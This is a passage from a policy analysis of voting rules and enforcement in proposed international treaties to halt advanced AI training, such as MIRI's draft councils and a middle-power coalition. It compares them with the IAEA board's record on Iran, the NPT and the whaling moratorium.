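| Appoint or recall the director-general | 10 | 6 |
| Amend the treaty | Every member of the treaty | 1 member of the treaty |

The ten elected members could outvote the five permanent ones on ordinary decisions, even if two of the ten changed sides. If the United States and China voted together against everyone else, they would lose by 13 votes to two. A boycott by all five permanent members would not necessarily prevent a vote, because the quorum is ten, but it would if even one elected member were also absent.

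MIRI leaves the regional split of seats to an annex. If the annex copied the Security Council, Africa would have three elected seats, Asia and the Pacific two, Latin America and the Caribbean two, the Western group two and Eastern Europe one. Africa, Asia and Latin America would together have seven seats, one short of a majority. With China's vote they would have eight and could keep a limit in force even if every Western government objected. The United States, Britain, France, the two elected Western members and the Eastern European member would have six votes, enough to refuse an exemption. Real blocs would be less uniform, since Japan might hold an Asian seat and Argentina a Latin American one.

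The higher bar for exemptions makes the ban harder to loosen than to tighten, which suits MIRI's purpose, but there seems to be a gap. A simple majority can adopt any new training limit the director-general proposes, and the draft does not require the new limit to be lower. Eight members might therefore be able to raise the limit for everyone, although exempting a single project would take ten. An opponent could argue that a large increase changes the treaty's purpose and so needs an amendment. If that argument succeeded, any one government could block the increase.

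The amendment rule gives small states their greatest power. A third of the members must support considering an amendment, and any single member can defeat it. Since changes to the voting procedure count as amendments, Barbados could stop the great powers from giving themselves vetoes. The same rule would let Britain, France and Russia keep their designated seats forever, wherever AI is developed. None of those three is a frontier state, while suppliers such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to be elected to seats.

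The UN Security Council also has 15 seats, but its voting rule is very different. Under Article 27 of the Charter, a substantive decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. The ten elected members have enough votes to reach nine alone, but they cannot pass anything that a permanent member votes against. Any seven of them can block a decision by withholding their support, because that leaves at most eight votes in favour. If 14 members voted to lower a training limit and the United States voted no, the measure would fail in the Security Council but pass under MIRI's draft.

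MIRI's draft copies the seats of the UN Security Council but leaves out the vetoes that made the great powers willing to accept the Council in 1945. This makes the proposed body more legitimate than the Council, but it is doubtful that the great powers would accept it. An American government would have to sign a treaty under which eight other governments could tighten the limits on American companies. The White House has objected to much weaker forms of global governance.

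The council would also have trouble enforcing its decisions. It could call for sanctions or recommend what MIRI calls "protective actions", which range from trade restrictions to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI facilities. Individual states would have to carry these out, and they could act without prior approval because the council reviews each action afterwards. Eight elected members might find the United States in violation but would have few ways to make it stop, while the United States could bomb a data centre in one of their countries and justify the strike to the council afterwards.

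### Two seats, each with a veto

The council in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* begins with two members, the United States and China, and both must agree before it can act. Either can also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would set the detailed limits and coordinate inspections. The agreement's other members have no conference in which to vote.

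Non-frontier states would have no vote, individually or collectively, on any decision in the table above. The council may invite selected members to join a debate and show them sensitive information for that purpose. If an invited Kenyan delegation persuaded everyone except one of the two voters, the proposal would still fail.

Other members get smaller rights. They can request an inspection, ask another state to explain suspicious conduct, suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years. A state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. But an inspection needs the consent of both council members, so China could refuse one on its territory. Under the first draft, a majority of the council could order an inspection, although the inspected state would still have a say over which inspectors came.

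Perhaps the most useful right is a place in the Research Controls division, to which every member sends a representative. The division decides which research is permitted and which is restricted, and this would matter to computer scientists everywhere. Brazil's representative could argue for protecting a method that Brazilian hospitals use, but the United States or China could veto the result.

The drafts differ most in how the agreement can be amended. In the second, an amendment takes effect once the two council members agree, with no further ratification, so the terms could change after a state joins without that state's consent. The state could leave with a year's notice, but during that year it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The Netherlands would therefore lose a great deal by leaving over an amendment it opposed.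 The first draft has the same terms for leaving, but the Netherlands could have blocked the amendment.

MIRI says that the council may grow to include states with significant power or specific leverage over AI, and leaves its membership to negotiation. Its May 2026 summary is less encouraging, describing the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" American and Chinese. Under the consensus rule, a new member would go from having no vote to having a veto. The United States and China would therefore have a good reason to admit nobody, even if they were willing to give India or the Netherlands some smaller influence. The notes to the draft name the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, but that board has 35 members (Mayhew, 2026, *A Long and Tiresome Journey*).

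### Who pays, who sees the secrets and who approves a training run

In the first draft, every member contributes to the budget on a scale derived from the UN's, with a minimum and a maximum. In the second, only the council members pay. Poor countries therefore pay nothing, but the two governments that control the technical body also supply all of its regular income.

Members of either body would still have to find and guard the chips on their own territory. MIRI expects the cost of monitoring to deter smaller countries especially, and suggests that richer members share it and provide technical help. Members could also use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work. For a country with almost no computing power, access to them might be worth more than a council seat. The council could also withhold that access from a member that caused trouble.

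The rules on information differ more. The agency in the first draft would keep what it learned about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation. In that case, it would give all members enough information to judge the case, so Kenya would see as much as the United States. In the second draft, the technical body must pass everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments, and other members have no equivalent right.

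MIRI has a reasonable argument for this. Neither government is likely to trust an international office's word that its rival is complying, so each needs the raw evidence for its own intelligence agencies to examine. But the rule also covers evidence from third countries. An Indian company training a mid-sized model would have to report all its code and data, which staff could review at the training site. India's main competitors in AI would receive the reports and inspection results, while India would receive theirs only by invitation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) identifies states' willingness to accept the necessary monitoring as a key issue for any such agreement. States would more easily accept monitoring that applied in both directions.

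Permission for mid-sized runs follows the same pattern. Under the first draft, a developer's government reports the run to the agency, whose staff review it. If the staff do not reply within 30 days, the run may go ahead. The agency can extend this deadline, and the government can appeal to the director-general or the council if the delay is excessive. Under the second draft, inspectors from the United States and China must be present at the site, and each must approve the run in writing.

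A cluster of 16 H100s takes about a week to reach 10^22 operations, so this rule would apply to many projects that are not frontier AI. Either inspector could stop a university in Lagos from training a model, but no Nigerian official would have that power over anyone else. This is a clear example of the gatekeeping that Pakistan's foreign minister feared. The rule would at least bind the two governments as well, since an American training run would need a Chinese signature.

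### The thirty-day order

The drafts agree that if waiting would create a security risk, the director-general can immediately change the training limit, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundary of restricted research. This interim order lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The first response to an emergency therefore need not be slower with 15 council members than with two.

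Suppose researchers discover a cheaper training method on 1 March, and the director-general orders the limit cut from 10^24 operations to 3×10^23 the same day. At the end of the month, the 15-member council would spend up to 24 hours seeking consensus and then vote. Keeping the order would require a majority of those present and voting, which means eight votes if all 15 members voted, or six if only ten did. A tie would end the order. In the two-member council, either government could end it by refusing to approve it.

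The old limit would then return, and a developer could quickly train up to it. By MIRI's figures, a run of 10^24 operations would take 10,000 H100s a little over a day, or 1,000 about 12 days. Thirty days is long enough to examine the new method, but the order would provide almost no protection after it lapsed.

The second draft has a partial remedy. A run between the old limit and the proposed lower one would still need written approval from both countries' inspectors, so either country could block it. If China vetoed the lower limit, American inspectors could refuse each declared run in that range and get much the same result. This would not work for the other two kinds of interim order, because not every small cluster or research project needs the inspectors' approval.

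It is also unclear whether a veto would have to wait 30 days. The second draft gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, and MIRI elsewhere describes the emergency changes as lasting 30 days "unless the Council objects". If a government could object immediately, the speed of the response would still depend on the council. Neither draft specifies whether the director-general could reissue the same order on day 31.

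The director-general alone decides whether to issue the order, so the choice of director-general would matter a great deal. Six council members can block a candidate under the first draft, while either the United States or China can do so under the second. Once in office, though, the director-general would be fairly secure under the second draft, because both governments must agree to a dismissal.

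### Testing the case for a small council

MIRI's main argument for two seats is that power over AI is already concentrated in the United States and China. No agreement works without them, they will have an outsized say whatever its terms, and they will not join unless it serves their interests. All of this seems right, but it supports giving the two countries a veto and does not explain why everyone else should have no vote. A double majority would give both countries a veto and still let the other members vote.

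MIRI also argues that the agreement will be more responsive if fewer parties have to approve changes. Two governments can arrange a meeting faster than fifteen, but in a council of two that requires consensus, either one can block a decision.

As a crude calculation, suppose each member independently has a 70% chance of supporting a lower limit. Two members will both support it 49% of the time, while at least eight of fifteen will do so about 95% of the time. Real votes are not independent, since allies often vote together and all governments see some of the same evidence. The advantage also reverses when support is low. If each member has a 30% chance, the figures are 9% for the pair and 5% for the fifteen. The argument from responsiveness is therefore weaker than it looks, because the larger council is more likely to act when most governments favour acting, and it has a 24-hour limit on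 discussion.

MIRI says consensus also protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax its limits. If Washington wanted to restart large training runs because of a recession, Beijing could refuse. But the limit has to keep falling as training methods improve, and MIRI expects some improvement to continue even though its draft restricts research to slow it. If the two governments cannot agree on a reduction, the limit stays where it is and gradually permits more dangerous models.

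Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* finds a similar trade-off between a UN-led project and a smaller coalition. The coalition would be more feasible and less vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council, but less legitimate. The comparison applies imperfectly to a halt because it concerns a joint project to build AGI (AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks). In particular, Forethought's coalition is less likely to include China, whereas MIRI's depends on China.

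MIRI expects nearly all other states to join even though the agreement would give them no vote, partly because they would come to understand the danger and partly because of what the two powers could offer or withhold. Only members could own or operate large quantities of AI chips, and states that stayed out could face trade restrictions and sanctions. Many governments probably would sign under those conditions, but their signatures would be weak evidence that they regard the arrangement as fair.

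MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) makes a more attractive comparison, to wartime alliances. Britain and the United States worked with the Soviet Union against Germany, and more than 40 other countries joined them, because they feared defeat more than they distrusted one another. Small allies in a war often follow their larger allies' plans. If governments came to fear superintelligence as much as the Allies feared Germany, they might not insist on a vote.

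The comparison also suggests that they would start to insist after a halt had lasted several years. MIRI notes that coalitions last only as long as the threat does, and it expects that a halt may have to continue for decades. A successful halt would produce no disasters to remind people why they agreed to it. Governments that accepted American and Chinese inspectors in the first year might resent them by the tenth, especially if their own economies had suffered and they had no way to change the rules.

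The most serious problem with a two-member council is that the suppliers, Taiwan and the Netherlands, would have no guaranteed vote on the monitoring rules. MIRI calls them key players alongside the United States and China. Its plan requires monitoring of every factory that makes AI chips, and a factory that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making them. The United States and China could probably force both suppliers to comply, but inspectors would learn more from a government that wanted the system to work.

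MIRI sketches a gradual path to adopting the agreement, in which the United States and China first exchange information and set up secure channels between senior officials, then negotiate limits, and bring in other countries along the way. The dialogue and incident channel that Washington announced in September 2026 look like early steps in this process. If the two governments continue, they may settle most of the rules before any non-frontier state can ask for a seat.

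### A coalition of middle powers

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, have proposed that middle powers form a coalition by binding treaty without waiting for the United States and China. The coalition would put pressure on anyone who tries to build superintelligence, including those two countries. There is no agreed definition or list of middle powers (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The term usually covers states such as Canada, Germany, Japan, India and Brazil, which have considerable influence but less than the United States or China.

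The argument starts from a middle power's limited choices. It cannot win a race to superintelligence or stop the race by itself. It could ally with one superpower and hope that the superpower wins and respects its sovereignty. But this helps only if the superpower keeps control of what it builds, which the ally cannot ensure. A middle power that takes seriously both the threat to its sovereignty and the risk of losing control of superintelligence therefore has a reason to want nobody to build it.

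The coalition would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. Its members would also agree on red lines for dangerous AI research and a penalty for crossing each one. The penalties would escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. All members would impose them together, so a country that retaliated would have to spread its retaliation across the whole coalition. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right to self-defense.

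This moves most of the decisions to the negotiation, before any crisis. Members would not have to debate an embargo if they had already agreed that a certain kind of research would trigger one. Somebody would still have to determine that a developer had crossed a red line, probably from incomplete evidence about a secret project. A unanimity rule would let the superpowers block an embargo by swaying one government, while a majority rule would commit members to an embargo they had voted against.

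The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its people. The 20 states that signed the Call for Control at its launch would not qualify, since they currently have roughly 15% of world output and 6% of world population. The European Union and India together would meet both requirements, but India's government has defended each nation's right to develop its own models. The population requirement gives large developing countries some bargaining power, since a coalition of rich states could not bring the treaty into effect without them.

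At its minimum size, the coalition would close about a fifth of the world economy to American and Chinese AI services. That would hurt the companies but not stop them from training. The proposal relies on growth. Each new member would make it more costly to stay outside, which would bring in more members. Eventually, one superpower might join to isolate the other, which would then have to follow.

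The threshold is meant to be low enough to reach without a superpower and high enough for the coalition to matter. It would also spare early signatories from having to start an economic conflict before they had enough partners.

If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea were members, the export controls would reach the parts of the chip industry that are hardest to replace, but they would still do little about chips already installed. The plan acknowledges that timing is critical. If Washington or Beijing believed that superintelligence was only a few years away, it might accept enormous economic losses to develop it first. The plan gives this as its reason for including the more extreme measures.

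For a verification system, they suggest using the part of MIRI's agreement that covers training, chips and research. This would leave out the article that creates the two-member council. But in MIRI's second draft, the article on training provides for the American and Chinese inspectors, so a coalition that copied it unchanged would need two non-member governments' permission for its own mid-sized training runs. The middle powers would have to replace the inspectors with their own. They would also need to decide what to offer a superpower that applied to join, since it would presumably ask for the veto that MIRI's draft gives it.

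### Whether Washington could pick off members one by one

In January 2026, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney told the World Economic Forum in Davos that countries caught between the great powers could "compete with each other for favor" or combine (Taipei Times, 2026). He was speaking about great-power rivalry in general, but states without frontier AI developers would face the same choice, and a superpower would have good reason to encourage them to compete.

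The coalition plan assumes that members will share the burden of retaliation, but critics argue that the United States could deal with each of them separately. It might threaten one member with tariffs and offer another early access to a new model. The first to leave would avoid punishment and perhaps gain a reward. Those that stayed would face the same pressure with fewer partners, which would make the next departure easier. China could do something similar.

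The threat is credible, since the Council on Foreign Relations describes the current US administration as using tariffs as punishment. The rewards could also be large. Chatham House says a middle power that commits itself to one superpower's AI ecosystem might get guaranteed access, preferential treatment, security and lower costs. Forethought advises middle powers to secure access to frontier AI and to build up factories, robots and other industries that powerful AI would need. A government that followed this advice would improve its position in a world with superintelligence, but would not necessarily join an attempt to prevent superintelligence.

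One of the plan's authors conceded that this was a good point and that the first version had not addressed it. The author suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect, but put more weight on conviction. The author argued that a government that joined for minor advantages would be easy to buy off, while leaders would be much harder to tempt if they believed the best they could expect from superintelligence was the effective end of their state under American dominance.

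Penalties might hold an existing coalition together, but they would also make governments more reluctant to join. A finance minister who already feared American tariffs would also have to fear the coalition's. The appeal to conviction is more persuasive, but it leaves fewer possible members. Few of the leaders who spoke at the UN in September 2026 expressed anything close to that belief, and voters could replace those who did.

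In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht praises the plan for being honest about what it would take to change American policy from outside, but argues that no government would adopt it. He thinks the strategy is all-or-nothing, leaves no way to back out, and offers great rewards for defecting. He also thinks the plan would damage the people promoting it, because middle powers would see them as asking for a sacrifice of national interests, and Americans would see them as trying to regulate the US economy without Americans' consent.

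Leicht still thinks that middle powers with important positions in the chip supply chain have real leverage over AI development. Using it would be economically suicidal, in his view, but they might do it anyway if AI harmed them badly enough over the next few years. A handful of supplier countries would then be imposing a halt, with no council and no vote for other countries.

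## The nuclear agency's board: seats for the most advanced and seats for the regions

In June 1946, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international authority to control uranium and all dangerous atomic work. The Americans would give up their bombs once the controls were working. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. A July 1946 report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, quotes him: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

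The Soviet Union was in much the same position as a country running second in AI. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Baruch Plan would have stopped him while the Americans still had their bombs, and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned it as a device for preserving the American monopoly. The Soviets also objected that the new agency would punish violators by majority vote, outside the Security Council. According to a summary of their argument held by the National Library of New Zealand, they expected Washington to control the agency because it could always count on a majority.

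The commission's vote supported that complaint. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that 10 of the 12 members backed the plan on 30 December, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. But the plan still needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and according to a US Department of Energy history, it was a dead letter by early 1947.

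Keeping the veto might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Forty years later Andrei Gromyko, who had negotiated for the Soviet side, was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The plan's failure is therefore weaker evidence against MIRI's draft 15-seat council than it first appears. Still, a government that expects to lose the important votes has little reason to sign, and the other members of MIRI's council could outvote the United States and China.

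### How the board fills its 35 seats

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a more modest body in 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957. It spreads peaceful nuclear technology and applies *safeguards*, the inspections and accounting used to check whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons. All members attend its annual General Conference, but a 35-member Board of Governors decides whether a country has broken its safeguards agreement.

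Article VI of the agency's Statute provides two ways to fill the board. Each year the outgoing board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, "including the production of source materials", which means uranium and thorium. The Statute also divides the world into eight areas: North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East. If none of the ten is in an area, the board also designates the most advanced member there. This usually brings the number of designated members to 13.

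The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms. Latin America has five seats, Western Europe and Africa four each, Eastern Europe three, the Middle East and South Asia two, and the two remaining areas outside North America one each. Several areas share the last two seats. An elected member cannot stand for immediate re-election, but the board can designate the same country every year. In 1969 the American delegation counted "11 de facto permanent members", according to Mayhew.

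Every member has one vote, and none has a veto. A simple majority of those present and voting decides most questions, and abstentions do not count as votes. The 13 designated members therefore cannot pass a resolution if all the elected members oppose it, and would need the support of five elected members to reach 18 votes.

### India, South Africa and the uranium producers

The first American draft, from 1955, would have given 10 of 16 seats to the main contributors of nuclear material and assistance. Burma feared a monopoly, and India's delegate warned that a board dominated by a few industrial countries would produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it.

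India could also change the text, as one of the 12 countries that negotiated the Statute in Washington in 1956. It was the first to propose dividing the world into eight regions. The final version kept eight regions and gave a seat to the most advanced member in each. India took the seat for South Asia on the first board in 1957, and Brazil, Australia and Japan also joined as the most advanced members in their regions.

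The seat for Africa and the Middle East went to South Africa, whose apartheid government denied most of its own people a vote. The rule guaranteed the region a seat but filled it on the basis of nuclear technology, regardless of whether neighbouring states wanted South Africa to represent them. An AI board with the same rule could seat a region's most advanced AI state even if its interests differed greatly from those of most states nearby.

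Uranium producers had a separate claim to seats. Belgium argued that the agency could not exist without them, and the Statute reserved two seats for Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal to share in rotation. A third seat went to a supplier of technical assistance. Much of Belgium's uranium came from Congo, then its colony, so Belgium owed its place on the board partly to Congolese ore.

The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could make a similar but stronger argument about chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. But the nuclear producers lost their reserved seats in 1973, when an amendment abolished the category. Four years later, Niger complained that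 Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, which included the principal producers of uranium, were still not properly represented.

An informal promise of board seats did little for African states. South Africa's delegate said the 1956 negotiators had an unwritten understanding that Africa and the Middle East would get two elected seats. In 1957 the conference elected Egypt but rejected Morocco. In 1961 it approved an amendment giving the area three elected seats but, at the same meeting, elected no African country. The board then invited Ghana and Tunisia to take part without voting, which a few members called "second-class membership". African countries won elected seats in 1963, after the amendment took effect. MIRI's two-member council would give its invited guests much the same status that Ghana and Tunisia had as invitees.

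### Why the 1999 enlargement is not in force

The agency's members found it far easier to add a board seat for one powerful country than for several weaker ones. In 1977 five states from Africa, the Middle East and South Asia asked for five more elected seats. Africa then had 23% of the agency's members (25 of 109) but only 15% of the board. Members argued about the request for 22 years. When China joined the agency in 1984, the board recommended an extra designated seat for it "unanimously and even without any discussion".

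In 1999 the conference approved an amendment that would enlarge the board to 43 members, 18 designated and 25 elected. More than 25 years later, the amendment still has no legal effect because it must first meet two conditions.

First, two-thirds of all IAEA members must formally accept the amendment. By 2025, 68 had done so, and 120 were needed. Eight of those acceptances had come since 2017, about one a year. As new countries joined the agency, the number required rose from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025, or by about 1.3 a year, so at those rates the shortfall grows each year.

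The second condition is a list that assigns every member to one of the eight areas. It needs approval from 90% of those voting in both the board and the conference. Arab governments opposed placing Israel in the area for the Middle East and South Asia before a peace settlement, and no list exists. Countries that belong to no area cannot stand for an elected seat. Kazakhstan spent about 30 years trying to join a group before the Far East group admitted it in 2025, and 12 members still have no group.

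The founders of an AI body should expect its first distribution of seats to last, particularly if one member can block any amendment, as in MIRI's first draft. They could write a formula that adjusts the distribution automatically. Spain proposed one for the IAEA in 1982, under which the board would grow with the membership and the designated seats would go to the countries with the most nuclear generating capacity. An AI body could use computing power as its measure. But developing countries largely ignored Spain's proposal, and any formula invites a dispute over what to count. In 1988 a working group tested six factors, including population, uranium output and financial contributions, and concluded that relying on any single one was futile.

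Delay has also weakened the board's claim to represent its members. It seated 23 of about 60 members (38%) in 1957 and seats 35 of about 180 (19%) today.

### How the board voted on Iran

The board has been voting on Iran's nuclear programme for more than 20 years. It has twice found that Iran broke its safeguards agreement and has twice reported the country to the UN Security Council.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
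|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Iran is in breach | 22 | 1 (Venezuela) | 12 |
| 4 February 2006 | Report Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 (Cuba, Syria, Venezuela) | 5 |
| 12 June 2025 | Iran is in breach | 19 | 3 (Burkina Faso, China, Russia) | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Iran must cooperate and account for its uranium | 19 | 3 (China, Niger, Russia) | 12 |
| 9 September 2026 | Report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 (China, Niger, Russia) | 8 |

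Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2005) lists the first vote country by country. Diplomats described the June 2025 vote to reporters, and the countries' positions became public. Sorted into the UN's regional groups, which differ from the agency's eight areas, the members that voted in favour were:

| UN regional group | September 2005 | February 2006 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
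| Eastern Europe | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 2 of 8 |
| Africa | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 6 |

For November 2025, diplomats named only the three opponents, according to the Associated Press (2025), so a full regional count is not possible.

States without nuclear weapons cast 18 of the 22 winning votes in September 2005 and 16 of the 19 in June 2025. Nine other states without nuclear weapons abstained each time, including Brazil, South Africa and Algeria. The Western countries therefore could not have passed either resolution with the votes of nuclear powers alone, but they did not need the support of most African or Asian countries.

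The abstentions did not change the results. If all 11 abstainers had opposed the June 2025 resolution, it would still have passed by 19 votes to 14, and the November one would have passed by 19 to 15 if its abstainers had done the same. Abstentions would have been decisive if a resolution had needed two-thirds of the whole board, or 24 votes. Only the one from February 2006 would then have passed. If a body required the same share of its members to approve an AI halt, an abstention would have the same effect as a vote against, which would give undecided governments a great deal of power.

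Members did not always vote on the evidence alone. In 2005, India voted for a finding of non-compliance against Iran, even though its government argued in the Embassy of India's *Explanation of Vote on Draft Resolution on the Iran Nuclear Issue* that the finding was "not justified". Observers cited in Nuclear Engineering International's *Iran feels the heat* attributed the vote to India's new relationship with the United States.

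Iran also lobbied board members. Iran International reported that before a vote in 2024, Iran's foreign minister called his counterparts in Algeria, Bangladesh, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Pakistan and South Africa. The following June, Burkina Faso voted against the resolution and the other five abstained, though they might all have voted the same way without the calls. In an AI case, the accused could be the United States or China, and either would have far more to offer an undecided member than Iran did.

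### Seven years to a finding

Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz became public in August 2002. The board took three years to declare a breach and more than four months after that to report it to the Security Council. The second case took longer. The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* dates the agency's investigation of uranium traces at undeclared sites to 2018, seven years before the board found a breach. The report to the Security Council required another vote and came 15 months after the finding.

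A developer could complete nine successive nine-month training runs in seven years. But voting caused little of the delay in Iran's case. The board meets at least quarterly and can pass a resolution in a day, while inspectors spent years asking Iran for explanations it did not provide. An AI body with monitors already inside every large data centre would probably get its evidence much faster, although a secret data centre could lead to the same kind of long dispute.

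The board's first report on Iran to the Security Council had some effect. China and Russia voted for it on the board, and the Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment in July 2006 and imposed sanctions that December. Iran continued to enrich uranium despite the order. It agreed to temporary limits in November 2013 and to long-term limits in 2015, in a deal that suspended the sanctions. The sanctions returned in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

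Events moved much faster after the second finding. Iran immediately announced a new enrichment plant "in a secure location" (Michigan Public, *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility*, 2025). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Inspectors had been due to visit a newly declared plant at Esfahan on the day the bombing began (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. After the November vote, it formally cancelled an agreement on letting inspectors back into the damaged sites.

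The board did not authorise the attack, and the timing does not show that the board's resolution caused it. But governments voting on an AI violation might reasonably worry that a finding would be used to justify an attack. MIRI's drafts would increase this worry because they let members attack a data centre before the council has reviewed the case.

China and Russia opposed the board's decision to report Iran to the Security Council again in September 2026. The Council met on 27 October, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic because either country could veto new sanctions. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that, as of 19 November, the agency had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. The agency still could not account for the 440.9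 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that it estimates Iran had before the June 2025 attacks. Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026) reports that this would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

Iran says that the attacks made safe inspections impossible and that its enemies are now using the disruption against it. Western governments reply that inspectors are ready to return and that Iran's obligations still apply. A majority of the agency's board can find Iran in breach, but it cannot force Iran to admit inspectors.

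### The bargain behind the inspections

Most countries accept IAEA inspections because of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on their nuclear material. In return, the treaty protects their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties, including the five, promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

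At a UN conference in 1968, states without nuclear weapons called for an IAEA board that reflected the views of more developing countries. Two years later, the agency's members approved an amendment that raised the number of elected seats from 12 to 22, the largest gain for these states in the agency's history. It probably helped that the new Non-Proliferation Treaty needed their signatures. States without frontier AI developers may likewise have the most influence over an AI agreement before they join it.

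Many of these states complain that they kept their side of the bargain and the nuclear powers did not. All five recognised powers still have nuclear weapons, and the NPT set no date for giving them up. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty banning the weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. India never signed the NPT, which it considers discriminatory, and tested a bomb in 1974.

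The nuclear powers can answer that the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. But most of that reduction came through agreements between Washington and Moscow in which other countries had no vote, and the distinction between the two classes of state remains.

A general AI halt would be fairer in one respect, because it would bind the leading countries from its first day. But other countries would again have to rely on promises, this time of access to existing models. Pakistan, which stayed outside the NPT and built its own bomb, has already warned of gatekeeping. An AI treaty could reduce the problem by setting dates for access, or by letting poorer members suspend some duties if access never came.

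### An IAEA for AI would have to judge its leaders

The board's record offers little evidence about how leading states would respond to a halt. It has found Iran, Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya and Syria in breach of their safeguards agreements, but none was among the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. The NPT does not require those five states to put their weapons programmes under safeguards, so the board has no occasion to order the United States or Russia to stop making warheads. An AI body would almost immediately have to give that kind of order to its two most powerful members.

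This difference also changes the incentives of the advanced members. The United States and its allies can support strict inspections of Iran without exposing American weapons to the same inspectors. On an AI board, the seats designated for the most advanced countries would go to governments whose own companies the board oversees, so an American vote for stricter rules would restrict American companies.

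Belfield's proposal partly reproduces the nuclear arrangement. An International AI Agency would monitor national rules for frontier training, and countries without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips. This would put strong pressure on countries that buy chips from abroad, but much less on the United States, whose companies design most of these chips. China could respond by making more of its own.

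Belfield expects the agency to grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes and the AI summits. The paper's 2024 list of the network's members was the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France, Germany, Italy and the European Union. It included neither China nor any country in Africa or Latin America, although Kenya had joined by the time the network formally launched that November. The IAEA's history suggests that this starting point would matter, since 12 countries settled the main terms of its board in 1956 and then defended them at a conference of 86.

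MIRI's second draft cites the IAEA board as a model for a larger council. But the council would decide by consensus, so it would lack majority voting, the board's most useful feature for small states.

Article VI counts the production of source materials as part of being advanced, so a country can qualify for what it supplies as well as what it builds. An AI treaty could count the production of advanced chips and chipmaking machines in the same way, which would give the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea a good claim to designated seats. Taiwan would benefit only if the members also agreed to admit it.

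## The whaling moratorium: one vote per state, and a right to opt out

Unlike the nuclear agency's board, the International Whaling Commission (IWC) has told its most advanced members to stop their main activity. In July 1982 its members voted to end commercial whaling, and most of the countries in the majority had no whaling industry. The outvoted states included Japan and the Soviet Union, which both sent fleets to the Antarctic. The moratorium is the closest precedent for non-frontier states halting AI training, and on the whole it worked.

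### Ninety days to object

Fifteen governments signed the whaling convention in Washington in 1946. Any country can join for a modest fee, even one without a coast, as Switzerland and Mongolia have. The convention, available on GovInfo, gives each member one vote. A simple majority decides ordinary business, but changing the binding rules on catches and sanctuaries requires three-quarters of the members voting. Abstentions do not count as votes.

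No member has a veto, but a member that loses a vote on a new rule can exempt itself by objecting within 90 days. If one government objects, the others get another 90 days to do the same. Japan's objection to the moratorium exempted only Japan, whereas a veto would have kept whaling legal for every member.

### Where the majority came from

The United States first proposed a ten-year moratorium in 1972, when the commission had 14 members. Four voted for it, six voted against and four abstained. The commission had about 20 members for the rest of the decade, and the eight to ten that followed Japan could always prevent a three-quarters majority. Then 18 countries joined between 1980 and 1982, according to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (1982), the record of a US congressional hearing.

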